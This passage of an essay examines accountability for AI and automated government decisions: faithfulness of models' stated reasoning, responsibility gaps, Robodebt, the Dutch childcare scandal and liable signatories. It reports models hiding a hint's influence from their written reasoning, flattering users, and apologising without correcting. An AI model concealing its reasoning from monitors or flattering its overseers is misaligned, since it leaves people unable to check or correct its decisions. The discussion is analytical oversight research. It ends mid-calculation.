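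Faithfulness also varies with the difficulty of the task. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), all eleven models sometimes followed a simple hint without disclosing it, at rates that differed roughly tenfold. When the hint took more work to use, the models disclosed nearly all of its influence, with one clear exception. This suggests that written reasoning is more likely to reveal an elaborate fraud, which an AI system might have to work through in writing, than an AI grant scorer's prejudice about a postcode or a surname, which needs no working out.

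Another test measures whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning steps it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined 16 models and found that in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which had extensive training in reasoning, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on a set of medical questions. An unnecessary step is not always false. A judge, for example, may give two grounds for a ruling when either would be enough.

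It is unclear whether models' stated reasoning is becoming more faithful over time. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models designed to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful.

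An explanation may faithfully describe a model's reasoning without justifying its answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. A forum therefore cannot use the accuracy of an explanation to judge whether the decision was right. It also cannot rely on how expert the explanation sounds. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026), explanations with recognisable chess ideas were not reliably more accurate, and adding a random but plausible explanation could make a model less likely to choose the correct move.

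*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports a test in which language models classified examples from tables of data and described their decision rule. The researchers plotted each stated rule against the data and found that it did not fit in 14 of 20 tasks. Grant applications resemble these tables. A department that printed such a rule in its refusal letters would give applicants a criterion that failed to separate the deserving cases from the others.

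### Whether a stated reason holds in the next case

Commitment is easier to test than explanation, because the tester doesn't need to know what happened inside the model. The tester changes the fact the model cited as its reason and checks whether the decision changes. *Position* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the model's behaviour in the altered case matches what the reasoning implied.

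Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested a situation much like a refused application. Small open models chose between candidates, such as films in a trivia question, and named a fact missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. As a control, he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. In one part of the study, among cases where only one of the two sentences led the model to choose the rejected candidate, the relevant sentence did so 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant one. The effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original models chose among six candidates instead of four.

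About 32% of the specific complaints in Rastogi's study were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. If an applicant were told that a grant was refused because a document was missing, but the document was already in the file, the applicant could prove the error, whether or not it had caused the refusal.

Other results are more favourable to the models. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would reverse their own classification of it. Larger models were much better at finding an edit that worked. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanation helps others to predict what it will do in similar cases:

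gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The study found that explanations help observers predict related decisions. For example, if observers predicted 70 of 100 such decisions correctly from the original case alone and 78 after reading the explanation, the gain would be 8 percentage points. An applicant deciding whether to reapply may find this help more useful than a complete account of the model's internal workings.

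But a forum need not rely on the model's own account. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in a model and looks for its cause by editing the prompt. Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system changed the labels "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which is strong evidence that the labels had misled it. A full investigation cost about $1–2. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help predict which edits would change its behaviour. Training models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour did help, including in new settings, but training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results.

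Auditors could use the same method on the grant scorer by changing an applicant's postcode and running the file thirty times. They cannot do this with a caseworker, who would remember the file. In this respect a machine's decisions are easier to examine than a person's, provided the department gives auditors access to the system and keeps the version that made the decision.

An apology is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers showed six models that they had misjudged who wrote a text and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 began by thanking the user in 108 of its 114 sessions and referred to stereotyping in 68. The study calls this pattern "confession without correction". A parliamentary committee might find such answers frank and still have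 no reason to expect a different decision next time.

An explanation from one version of a model also does not guarantee how the next version will decide. If the supplier updates the grant scorer overnight, a reason that held the day before may no longer hold. The department can make the commitment itself by publishing the grounds on which it will refuse a grant and running old applications through each new version before adopting it. If the new version refuses a grant for a 1962 house because of the house's age, officials can stop the update or explain to the homeowner why the rule has changed.

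## How responsibility is lost among officials, suppliers and machines

Somebody needs to have the job of stopping a faulty update or writing to the homeowner about it, but in a large scheme nobody may have that job. Suppose the scorer refuses a grant for a house built in 1962 because a property register gives its date as 1995, the year it was extended, and the homeowner spends the winter in a cold house. Five people contributed to the refusal, and the department may also try to blame the homeowner for not catching the mistake, but each of them can decline blame without lying.

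| Person | What they can truthfully say | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | "I voted for grants for old houses. The act doesn't mention scoring." | Required the department to report its error rate |
| Minister | "Officials told me the system was lawful and tested, and I never see individual files." | Asked who had tested it, and on which houses |
| Policy official | "I chose the register because every other scheme uses it." | Checked some of its dates against real houses |
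| Supplier | "The software does what the contract specified, with the department's own data." | Warned that a single wrong date could decide a case |
| Caseworker | "I had forty files that day, and nothing on the screen marked the date as doubtful." | Compared the date with the survey in the file |
| Homeowner | "I sent every document the form asked for." | Appealed, if the letter had given the real reason |

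The excuses also depend on each other. The minister relies on the policy official, who relies on the supplier's tests, which used the department's data.

### Many hands and unpredictable machines

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson would judge each official separately, asking whether the person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. The caseworker's ignorance of the true date is a good excuse only if the survey was missing from the file or there was no time to read it. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person knew and could have changed.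 He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that gives nobody in it a reason to act differently.

When many people contribute to an outcome, the facts about who did what exist, and an inquiry with enough time and legal power can collect them. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the more radical claim that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what a machine does. He argued that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The maker or operator of a machine with a fixed program usually can, but a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

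The mistake about the 1962 house does not create a gap of this kind, because anyone who looked could have found it. A scorer might create one if it passed every test the department had reason to run, but later turned out to have learned to reject people who apply late on Sunday evenings.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), objected that this debate had treated responsibility as a single thing. They distinguished four gaps:

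- A culpability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody can fairly be blamed for it.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot understand or explain their own part in what happened.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an account from the officials who used the system.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build and use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm.

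They trace these gaps to organisations and laws as well as to opaque software. They propose designing people and machines together, so that the whole arrangement responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

The distinction between culpability and accountability matters in government because one can be missing without the other. Nobody might be culpable for the decisions of an automated scoring system, but the minister could still explain to a committee why the department bought the system, how it was tested and what the department will do for the people who were refused.

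### Blaming the nearest human

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the reverse, in which a person who barely controlled a system takes the blame for its failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused much more on pilot error than on the automation that had left the pilots out of practice. Prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver but not Uber, which fits the same pattern.

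Public opinion may encourage this loss of responsibility. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of fatal accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the person.

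In the grant scheme, the caseworker who signs the refusal is the human closest to the decision. Automation bias makes the caseworker's mistake predictable, which is a reason to hold the people who designed the job responsible too.

### Sceptics about the gap

Several philosophers think the responsibility gap is much smaller than Matthias believed, or does not exist. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, and can be responsible because they are in command. A head of department who can restrict or suspend the grant scorer is in a similar position. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible can take several forms, so people can still demand answers or improvements where punishment would make no sense.

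Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) and does not claim that someone is always responsible. He asks people who believe in a responsibility gap to specify when it occurs, and argues that they have exaggerated how much it would matter.

These arguments suggest that "nobody could have predicted it" is often an excuse. An official who installs an unpredictable system usually knows that it is unpredictable, and choosing it anyway is an ordinary human decision. That makes the official responsible for taking the risk, but not necessarily for each wrong refusal. If the tests were thorough and the old manual process made more mistakes, the risk may have been reasonable, in which case some refusals will have harmed people without anyone being at fault. The sceptics therefore seem only partly right about blame, but they seem right about answerability,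 because somebody always chose the system or chose to keep it.

### How Robodebt made debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can thoroughly lose track of who is responsible even when its software is predictable. Robodebt was simple automation, not AI. It compared two sets of records and did a division that a clerk could do on paper.

Australians on income support must report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds yearly totals. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, used those totals to look for people who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps, the first of which was

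averaged fortnightly income = income for the year ÷ 26

The system compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, it inferred that the person had hidden income.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. Their A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. The system therefore attributes A$6,500 in unreported earnings to the time on benefits, and the department asks for the corresponding benefits back. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, but people on income support often have casual or intermittent work.

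The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, a compliance officer would normally contact the person and look for evidence from employers and others, sometimes using averaging as a last resort. Under Robodebt, the department dropped that search and invited recipients to prove that the inference was wrong. If they did not, it demanded the money. Some of the alleged debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. By Christmas 2016, according to LSJ, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

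According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. The University of Sydney (2023) puts the number of people higher, at about 526,000, with 794,000 false debts. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices later gave evidence to a public inquiry.

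### The warnings

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, recorded the department's view that the plan needed new legislation. The submission that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March said the plan needed no new legislation, and did not mention averaging. The committee approved it.

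Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that individual tribunal members then ruled against averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme carried on. Heavy public criticism at the end of 2016 led to a pause in January 2017. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme then resumed. The department had meanwhile hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's problems, but later told it not to deliver a final report. The Solicitor-General did not advise that aspects of the averaging were unlawful until September 2019. Two months later, the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone. It later cancelled the debts and promised repayment.

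In July 2023 a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the Commission's complaints about dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis, and about four oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, that failed to hinder the scheme. There were bodies that could question officials at every stage, but an ombudsman who does not get the relevant legal advice can still reach the wrong answer.

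The Royal Commission also criticised ministers. It said that Christian Porter, social services minister from 2015 to 2017, "could not rationally have been satisfied" that the scheme was legal on the basis of his general knowledge (quoted in The New Daily, 2023). Stuart Robert, a later minister, told the inquiry that cabinet solidarity had required him to publicly defend figures he privately doubted.

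### What happened to the people involved

The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter and sent six people's cases to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services, resigned from the public service that month. In September 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that Campbell had breached the service's code of conduct 12 times and that her successor, Renée Leon, had breached it 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice. Both had already left the public service, so ordinary penalties such as demotion were no longer available.

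The anti-corruption body at first refused to investigate. The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024) reports that the body thought an investigation was unlikely to find significant new evidence and would add no value in the public interest. After hundreds of people complained, the inspector who oversees the body found the refusal flawed because the body's head had a conflict of interest with one of the six people referred to it. A former High Court judge reconsidered the matter, and an investigation began in April 2025.

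The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on 11 March 2026 and found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the revised plan would not use averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Campbell, Morrison, the senior official Catherine Halbert and the lawyer Annette Musolino of corruption. It also found that another manager, Malisa Golightly, had probably given the order to PwC, but she had died before the Royal Commission began.

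Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face charges over these findings. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the investigators could force witnesses to answer, but in exchange the law bars prosecutors from using those answers against them. Without the answers, there was not enough admissible evidence. Both had also retired. The power to compel answers made punishment harder, and a forum investigating an AI ruler's staff would face the same trade-off.

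The two inquiries disagreed most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he should have asked why his department had apparently dropped its view that the plan needed legislation, and that by not asking he allowed cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption investigators replied that ministers treated a cabinet submission as a guarantee from department heads that all the issues had been settled. The plan was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio, and committee members worked mainly from the finance department's summaries. The investigators also thought that asking would have achieved little, because his department would probably have told him that it now understood the plan better.

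The investigators' conclusion about corruption is persuasive, since carelessness is not dishonesty. But their reasoning also shows how excuses could pass down the hierarchy. Morrison could rely on the head of the department, who could rely on deputies, who could rely on their staff. Most of the staff sincerely believed at the time that automatic averaging was no different in principle from the earlier use of averaging as a last resort. The investigators said that ministerial responsibility applies regardless of personal fault, but that they were asking only the narrower question of honesty and good faith. Nobody else has since applied the broader test in a way that led to formal consequences for a minister. Voters removed the government in May 2022, but they were also deciding on much else.

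The government paid for most of the consequences with public money. In June 2026 Justice Beach (2026) approved a new settlement for victims in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It is worth A$548.5 million in all, according to The New Daily (2026), and comes on top of an earlier A$112 million. The total cost to the government now exceeds A$2.4 billion, more than the false debts it tried to collect.

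The blame for the scheme's errors fell on the recipients, whom the government treated as probable cheats and left to disprove a calculation they often could not see. Dutch tax officials did much the same to parents in the childcare benefits affair. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 the benefits agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother. Caseworkers had reasons to keep quiet. As recently as July 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reported a staff member's allegation that she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission.

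It is now harder for ministers to excuse themselves by saying they were not advised that a proposal needed legislation. The Royal Commission recommended that any legal advice on that question should accompany the proposal to cabinet, and the government says it has put this into effect.

### Whether algorithms protect officials from blame

The ministers responsible for Robodebt could blame their departments. Whether officials can blame an algorithm in the same way depends partly on how the public reacts, and experiments on this have had mixed results.

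In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people each. Participants blamed an AI program about as much as a human for the same decision, and they expected both to justify their decisions. But they gave the human more responsibility for present and future duties. People can apparently blame a machine while still thinking that a person should be responsible for the task.

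*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), by Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy, tested whether officials can avoid blame by following an algorithm's advice. In two experiments with three representative US samples, participants read about judges who followed or rejected such advice. They did not blame judges less for following it or more for rejecting it. The effect of an algorithm's advice did not differ significantly from that of advice from other sources. Participants who thought a judge was abdicating responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm blamed the judge more.

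People may avoid more blame by handing the whole decision to a machine. In a laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment for the resulting harm more easily than people who delegated it to another person. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, largely because they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced (*Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, 2023).

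Delegating to a machine can also make people less honest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, many of whom earned money according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12–16% were when they could have an AI system do it and set it a vague goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. An official who tells a system to "maximise savings" can likewise use the vagueness of the instruction to avoid responsibility, though misreporting a die roll for a small payment is very different from running a welfare system.

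The experiments suggest that officials who take an algorithm's advice get little protection from blame, and that those who delegate the decision entirely may get some. In all of the experiments, participants learn what happened and who or what decided, but Australians who received a debt notice in 2016 did not have that information.

### Who filters what the ruler sees

An official can also lose control of a decision while keeping every formal power to make it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) explains how, using Chinese imperial history. The emperor had the right to decide but could not read every report from a vast territory, so real power moved to whoever chose, arranged and summarised the documents that reached him. Niu uses the term "verification gap" for the difference between what reaches a ruler and what the ruler can check.

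After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they gave the work to palace eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers but over time gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others. This let them decide which problems the emperor treated as urgent, sometimes without having to forge anything.

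Niu also gives a cruder example from the late Qin dynasty, when the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some said nothing, and he later had those who called it a deer prosecuted. After that, nobody at court would correct him. Niu compares this with language models that learn from human ratings to agree with their users. The comparison is loose, because a flattering model doesn't frighten people into silence as Zhao Gao did, but in both cases the ruler stops hearing unwelcome facts.

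The Tang case fits AI in government better. An AI system that searches a department's files, ranks the results and drafts a recommendation determines which facts the minister considers, even if it has no legal power. The minister can approve a polished draft in a minute but may need a week to reconstruct the file behind it. Robodebt's cabinet committee already depended on human intermediaries in this way, since its members worked from summaries and paid little attention to the attachments. If a language model had written those summaries, the ministers could have given the same defence, and investigators might have had no one like Withnell to question about what was missing.

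Niu also tests one implication of the theory with data on several countries from 2016 to 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu reads this as consistent with capable governments absorbing failures internally, out of public view. The same pattern would appear if capable governments had fewer failures, and Niu presents the result as a test of plausibility, not a measure of safety. The historical argument is stronger evidence for the mechanism than these figures.

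Niu recommends adding friction that auditors can inspect, such as records of what evidence a system displayed, what it omitted and what happened when an official asked for verification. For example, a housing department could keep a full list of the files behind each AI-written briefing, and its minister could open five of the files left out every week, which would make it harder for the minister to truthfully claim ignorance.

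## Making a named official or minister liable for machine decisions

Regular spot checks leave a minister with fewer excuses, but a legislature could go further and require a signatory who is liable when the grant scorer goes wrong. That would settle in advance who must answer for its errors. It would work without anyone having to blame or deter the software, because the signatory would have a personal reason to look for faults before the refusals go out.

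### What the official would be signing

In the housing department, a caseworker might sign each refusal, certifying that the applicant doesn't qualify. A head of operations might instead certify the process once a month, confirming with a signature that the scorer ran on current data and that caseworkers checked the doubtful dates. Or a senior official might certify, before launch and after every update, that the system is fit to decide grants.

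The caseworker and the senior official would catch different faults. The caseworker can notice that a survey contradicts the property register, but not that the scorer rejects people who apply late on Sundays, because that shows up only across thousands of files. The senior official could find that pattern but would never see the wrong date recorded for one house.

The law must also specify what triggers liability and what defence the signatory has. Under strict liability, signatories are liable for a wrongful refusal however careful they were. Under a reasonable-steps rule, they are liable only if they failed to do what a competent person in the post would have done.

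Strict liability would end arguments about who told whom what, but it would also make managers liable for every failure, even when they may not be culpable. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a case in which a manager approves an AI tool that tested well, after hearing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts customers' wait from a month to two days and gives 95% of them the same outcome as before, but the other 5% suffer serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, though it calls the point arguable under current British rules. A reasonable-steps rule can excuse the manager for approving the tool, which seems defensible, and still hold them liable for leaving it running once the failures are known.

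*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) also offers an economic argument for a reasonable-steps rule. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of causing £1 billion of harm, proper testing would cut that chance to 2%, and the signatory has £500,000 to lose. Under strict liability, testing saves the signatory £40,000 by lowering their expected loss from £50,000 to £10,000. Under a reasonable-steps rule, a signatory who tested properly is not liable, so testing saves the whole £50,000. The more lenient rule therefore gives the stronger incentive to test, provided that a court can tell real testing from paperwork. Both savings are far smaller than the £80 million of expected harm to the public that testing would prevent.

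### Bankers, executives and engineers

Several professions already work under rules of this kind.

| Scheme | Who is liable | What they certify | Trigger | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime (UK banks, 2016) | Senior managers | Which parts of the business they are responsible for | A breach of the rules in their area | Reasonable steps, which the regulator must disprove |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | Chief executive and finance chief | That the accounts are accurate and they have evaluated the controls | Certifying a false report | For the criminal offence, not knowing it was false |
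| Engineer's seal (US states) | Licensed engineer | That they prepared or supervised the design | Negligent work, or sealing unsupervised work | The work met professional standards |

Parliament created the British regime after the financial crisis. The 2013 law would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped that rule before any regulator used it.

The closest case to a failed government system is the bank TSB's 2018 move to a new IT platform. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* reports that the failure affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' soundness, also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, for not taking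 reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its outsourcing properly. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) gives his fine as £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the PRA also found that he should not have given the bank's board the assurance he did. An official who tells a minister that a supplier's grant-scoring system is ready would be in much the same position.

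Such cases are uncommon. O'Connor, a commentator on financial regulation, calls the TSB fine a relatively rare action against an individual under the regime. Macfarlanes counts 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the conduct regulator, fined 18 individuals in 2025–26 and 13 the year before, but these fines cover every kind of misconduct. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to give their supervisor a favourable answer.

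Britain is applying the regime to AI without rewriting it. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, which LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) summarises. In November it reminded firms that obligations for AI agents stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected in Investment Week (2026) that the October examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Reasonable steps for an AI agent will probably have to be defined through enforcement cases, and managers who sign now don't know what those steps will be.

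The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the act, executives who knowingly certify a false report face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if they do it wilfully, but knowledge is hard to prove. Five former finance chiefs of the hospital company HealthSouth pleaded guilty to fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who said they had deceived him.

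The act also imposes some strict liability. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the two top executives must repay a year's bonuses and profits from share sales, even if the misconduct was someone else's. Maynard Jenkins, former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011, although regulators never accused him of taking part in the fraud. Evidence on whether investors value the signatures is mixed. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found in 2007 that share prices did not react when chief executives certified their accounts in 2002. Beverly Hirtle found in 2006 that bank shares rose, perhaps because outsiders find banks harder to assess.

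The engineer's seal is the oldest of these arrangements and in one respect the strongest, because many structures cannot lawfully be built until an engineer has sealed the plans. In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. A late change to the hanging rods had doubled the load on a connection, and no engineer had checked whether it would hold. Prosecutors brought no charges, but Missouri revoked the licence of the project engineer, Daniel Duncan. It also revoked the licence of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the plans, and did not accept his reliance on Duncan as an excuse.

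### Ministers and the Carltona principle

Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, a named minister is already responsible for everything a department does, including what its software does. A committee can question the housing minister about a wrong score from a computer as readily as about a wrong letter, though *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) argues that Parliament seems poorly equipped to scrutinise automated government. The sanction is political. No court enforces the convention, and a minister with the prime minister's support can usually stay in office.

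Whether software may lawfully exercise a minister's powers is a separate question. Acts of Parliament often give decisions to "the Secretary of State", who could not make them all personally. In 1943 the company Carltona challenged the requisitioning of its factory on the ground that an official had made the order. The Court of Appeal held that officials may exercise a minister's powers, since otherwise "public business could not be carried on". Under this rule, now called the Carltona principle, the official acts as the minister's alter ego. The minister hasn't delegated anything, as FTB Chambers (2020) explains, and the official's decision is legally the minister's own.

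The principle has limits. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1973 order detaining the Irish republican Gerry Adams was unlawful because the Secretary of State had not considered it personally. According to Daly's *Escape from Carltona?*, it mattered to the court that the power allowed indefinite detention.

The Carltona principle probably does not cover software. In an earlier deportation case, a judge said the decision must come from a person of suitable seniority for whom the Home Secretary accepts responsibility, and a program has no seniority. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, doubts that a minister could hand decisions to a machine without first being satisfied that it decides fairly and in a way that can be explained. The Supreme Court justice Lord Sales, in *AI and Public Law* (2025), warned against assuming that the principle extends to automated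 systems, or that a power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to a machine.

Parliament can make an official liable for machine decisions by statute. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. This comes close, but the act attaches no personal penalty to the officer's responsibility.

### Whether accountability must end in a person

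Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that a human being must ultimately be accountable. Their theory of "digital statecraft", the art of governing digital systems and governing with them, grants that an AI system can be answerable in a thin sense, because auditors can log, inspect and test it. But accountability requires someone who bears responsibility and whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. The theory also requires public authority to be traceable through an unbroken chain from civil servant to minister to parliament to voters. If the chain stops at a machine, no person is accountable, and having a second AI system review the first doesn't fix this.

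Engin and colleagues conclude that governments may never delegate certain decisions, however capable AI becomes. These are decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercion, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgment that nobody could specify beforehand. A human must take part in making each one. They don't assume that people decide better, and they accept that an algorithm may be more consistent and easier to inspect than a bureaucracy. But they argue that these advantages improve what the system does without settling who is accountable for it.

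The claim that a removable human must answer for machine decisions is persuasive, since nobody has yet built a machine that a forum could usefully punish. The claim that a human must be present at each decision is harder to defend, because ministers have always answered for decisions they never saw. Engin and colleagues could reply that some official saw each of those decisions, and they do argue that people who write rules in advance have not really decided the cases they failed to foresee. That is a good reason to send unforeseen cases to a person, but a weaker reason to have a person attend to every routine one, especially as they also dismiss nominal human review as accountability in form only.

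They add that the signatory should answer to the parliament responsible for the health service using the system. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, while the UK Parliament controls data protection and the regulation of medical devices. An official in London who signed for an AI system in a Scottish hospital would answer to the UK Parliament instead of the Scottish Parliament.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

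A scandal over childcare benefits in the Netherlands tested ministerial responsibility. From 2013, the tax administration used a self-learning model to score benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Caseworkers reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them why a score was high.

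Officials' decisions, together with the scores, ruined parents. Investigators pursued whole childminding agencies and their customers on suspicion of fraud, and officials applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs, or could not document it, had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs. Early official estimates put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 victims.

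In 2017 the agency's legal adviser Sandra Palmen wrote that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. The agency didn't follow her advice, and her memo became public only in 2020.

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and in December 2020 published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which also faulted parliament and the courts. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to pursue the tax administration or its staff. Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January but stayed on as a caretaker government. Rutte's party, the VVD, again came first in the election on 17 March, with 34 of 150 seats, one more than before. In January 2022 Rutte became head of a new cabinet, a coalition of the same four parties.

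Ministerial responsibility therefore led to a full public account and the government's formal removal, but the same prime minister returned to office. That isn't necessarily a failure, because voters were free to choose someone else and were also judging the government's handling of the pandemic. But resigning collectively two months before a scheduled election did little harm to most ministers. The individual departures may have hurt more. Eric Wiebes, who had earlier been responsible for the tax administration, left the government at once, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party.

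A liable signatory might have stopped the model from using nationality, since anyone certifying it could have read its list of risk factors. But the signatory would have had a good defence for the all-or-nothing rule, which did much of the damage, because the highest administrative court upheld that rule until October 2019.

### Fourteen seconds a decision

Suppose an official has to sign 2,000 grant decisions in an eight-hour day:

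28,800 seconds ÷ 2,000 decisions = 14.4 seconds per decision

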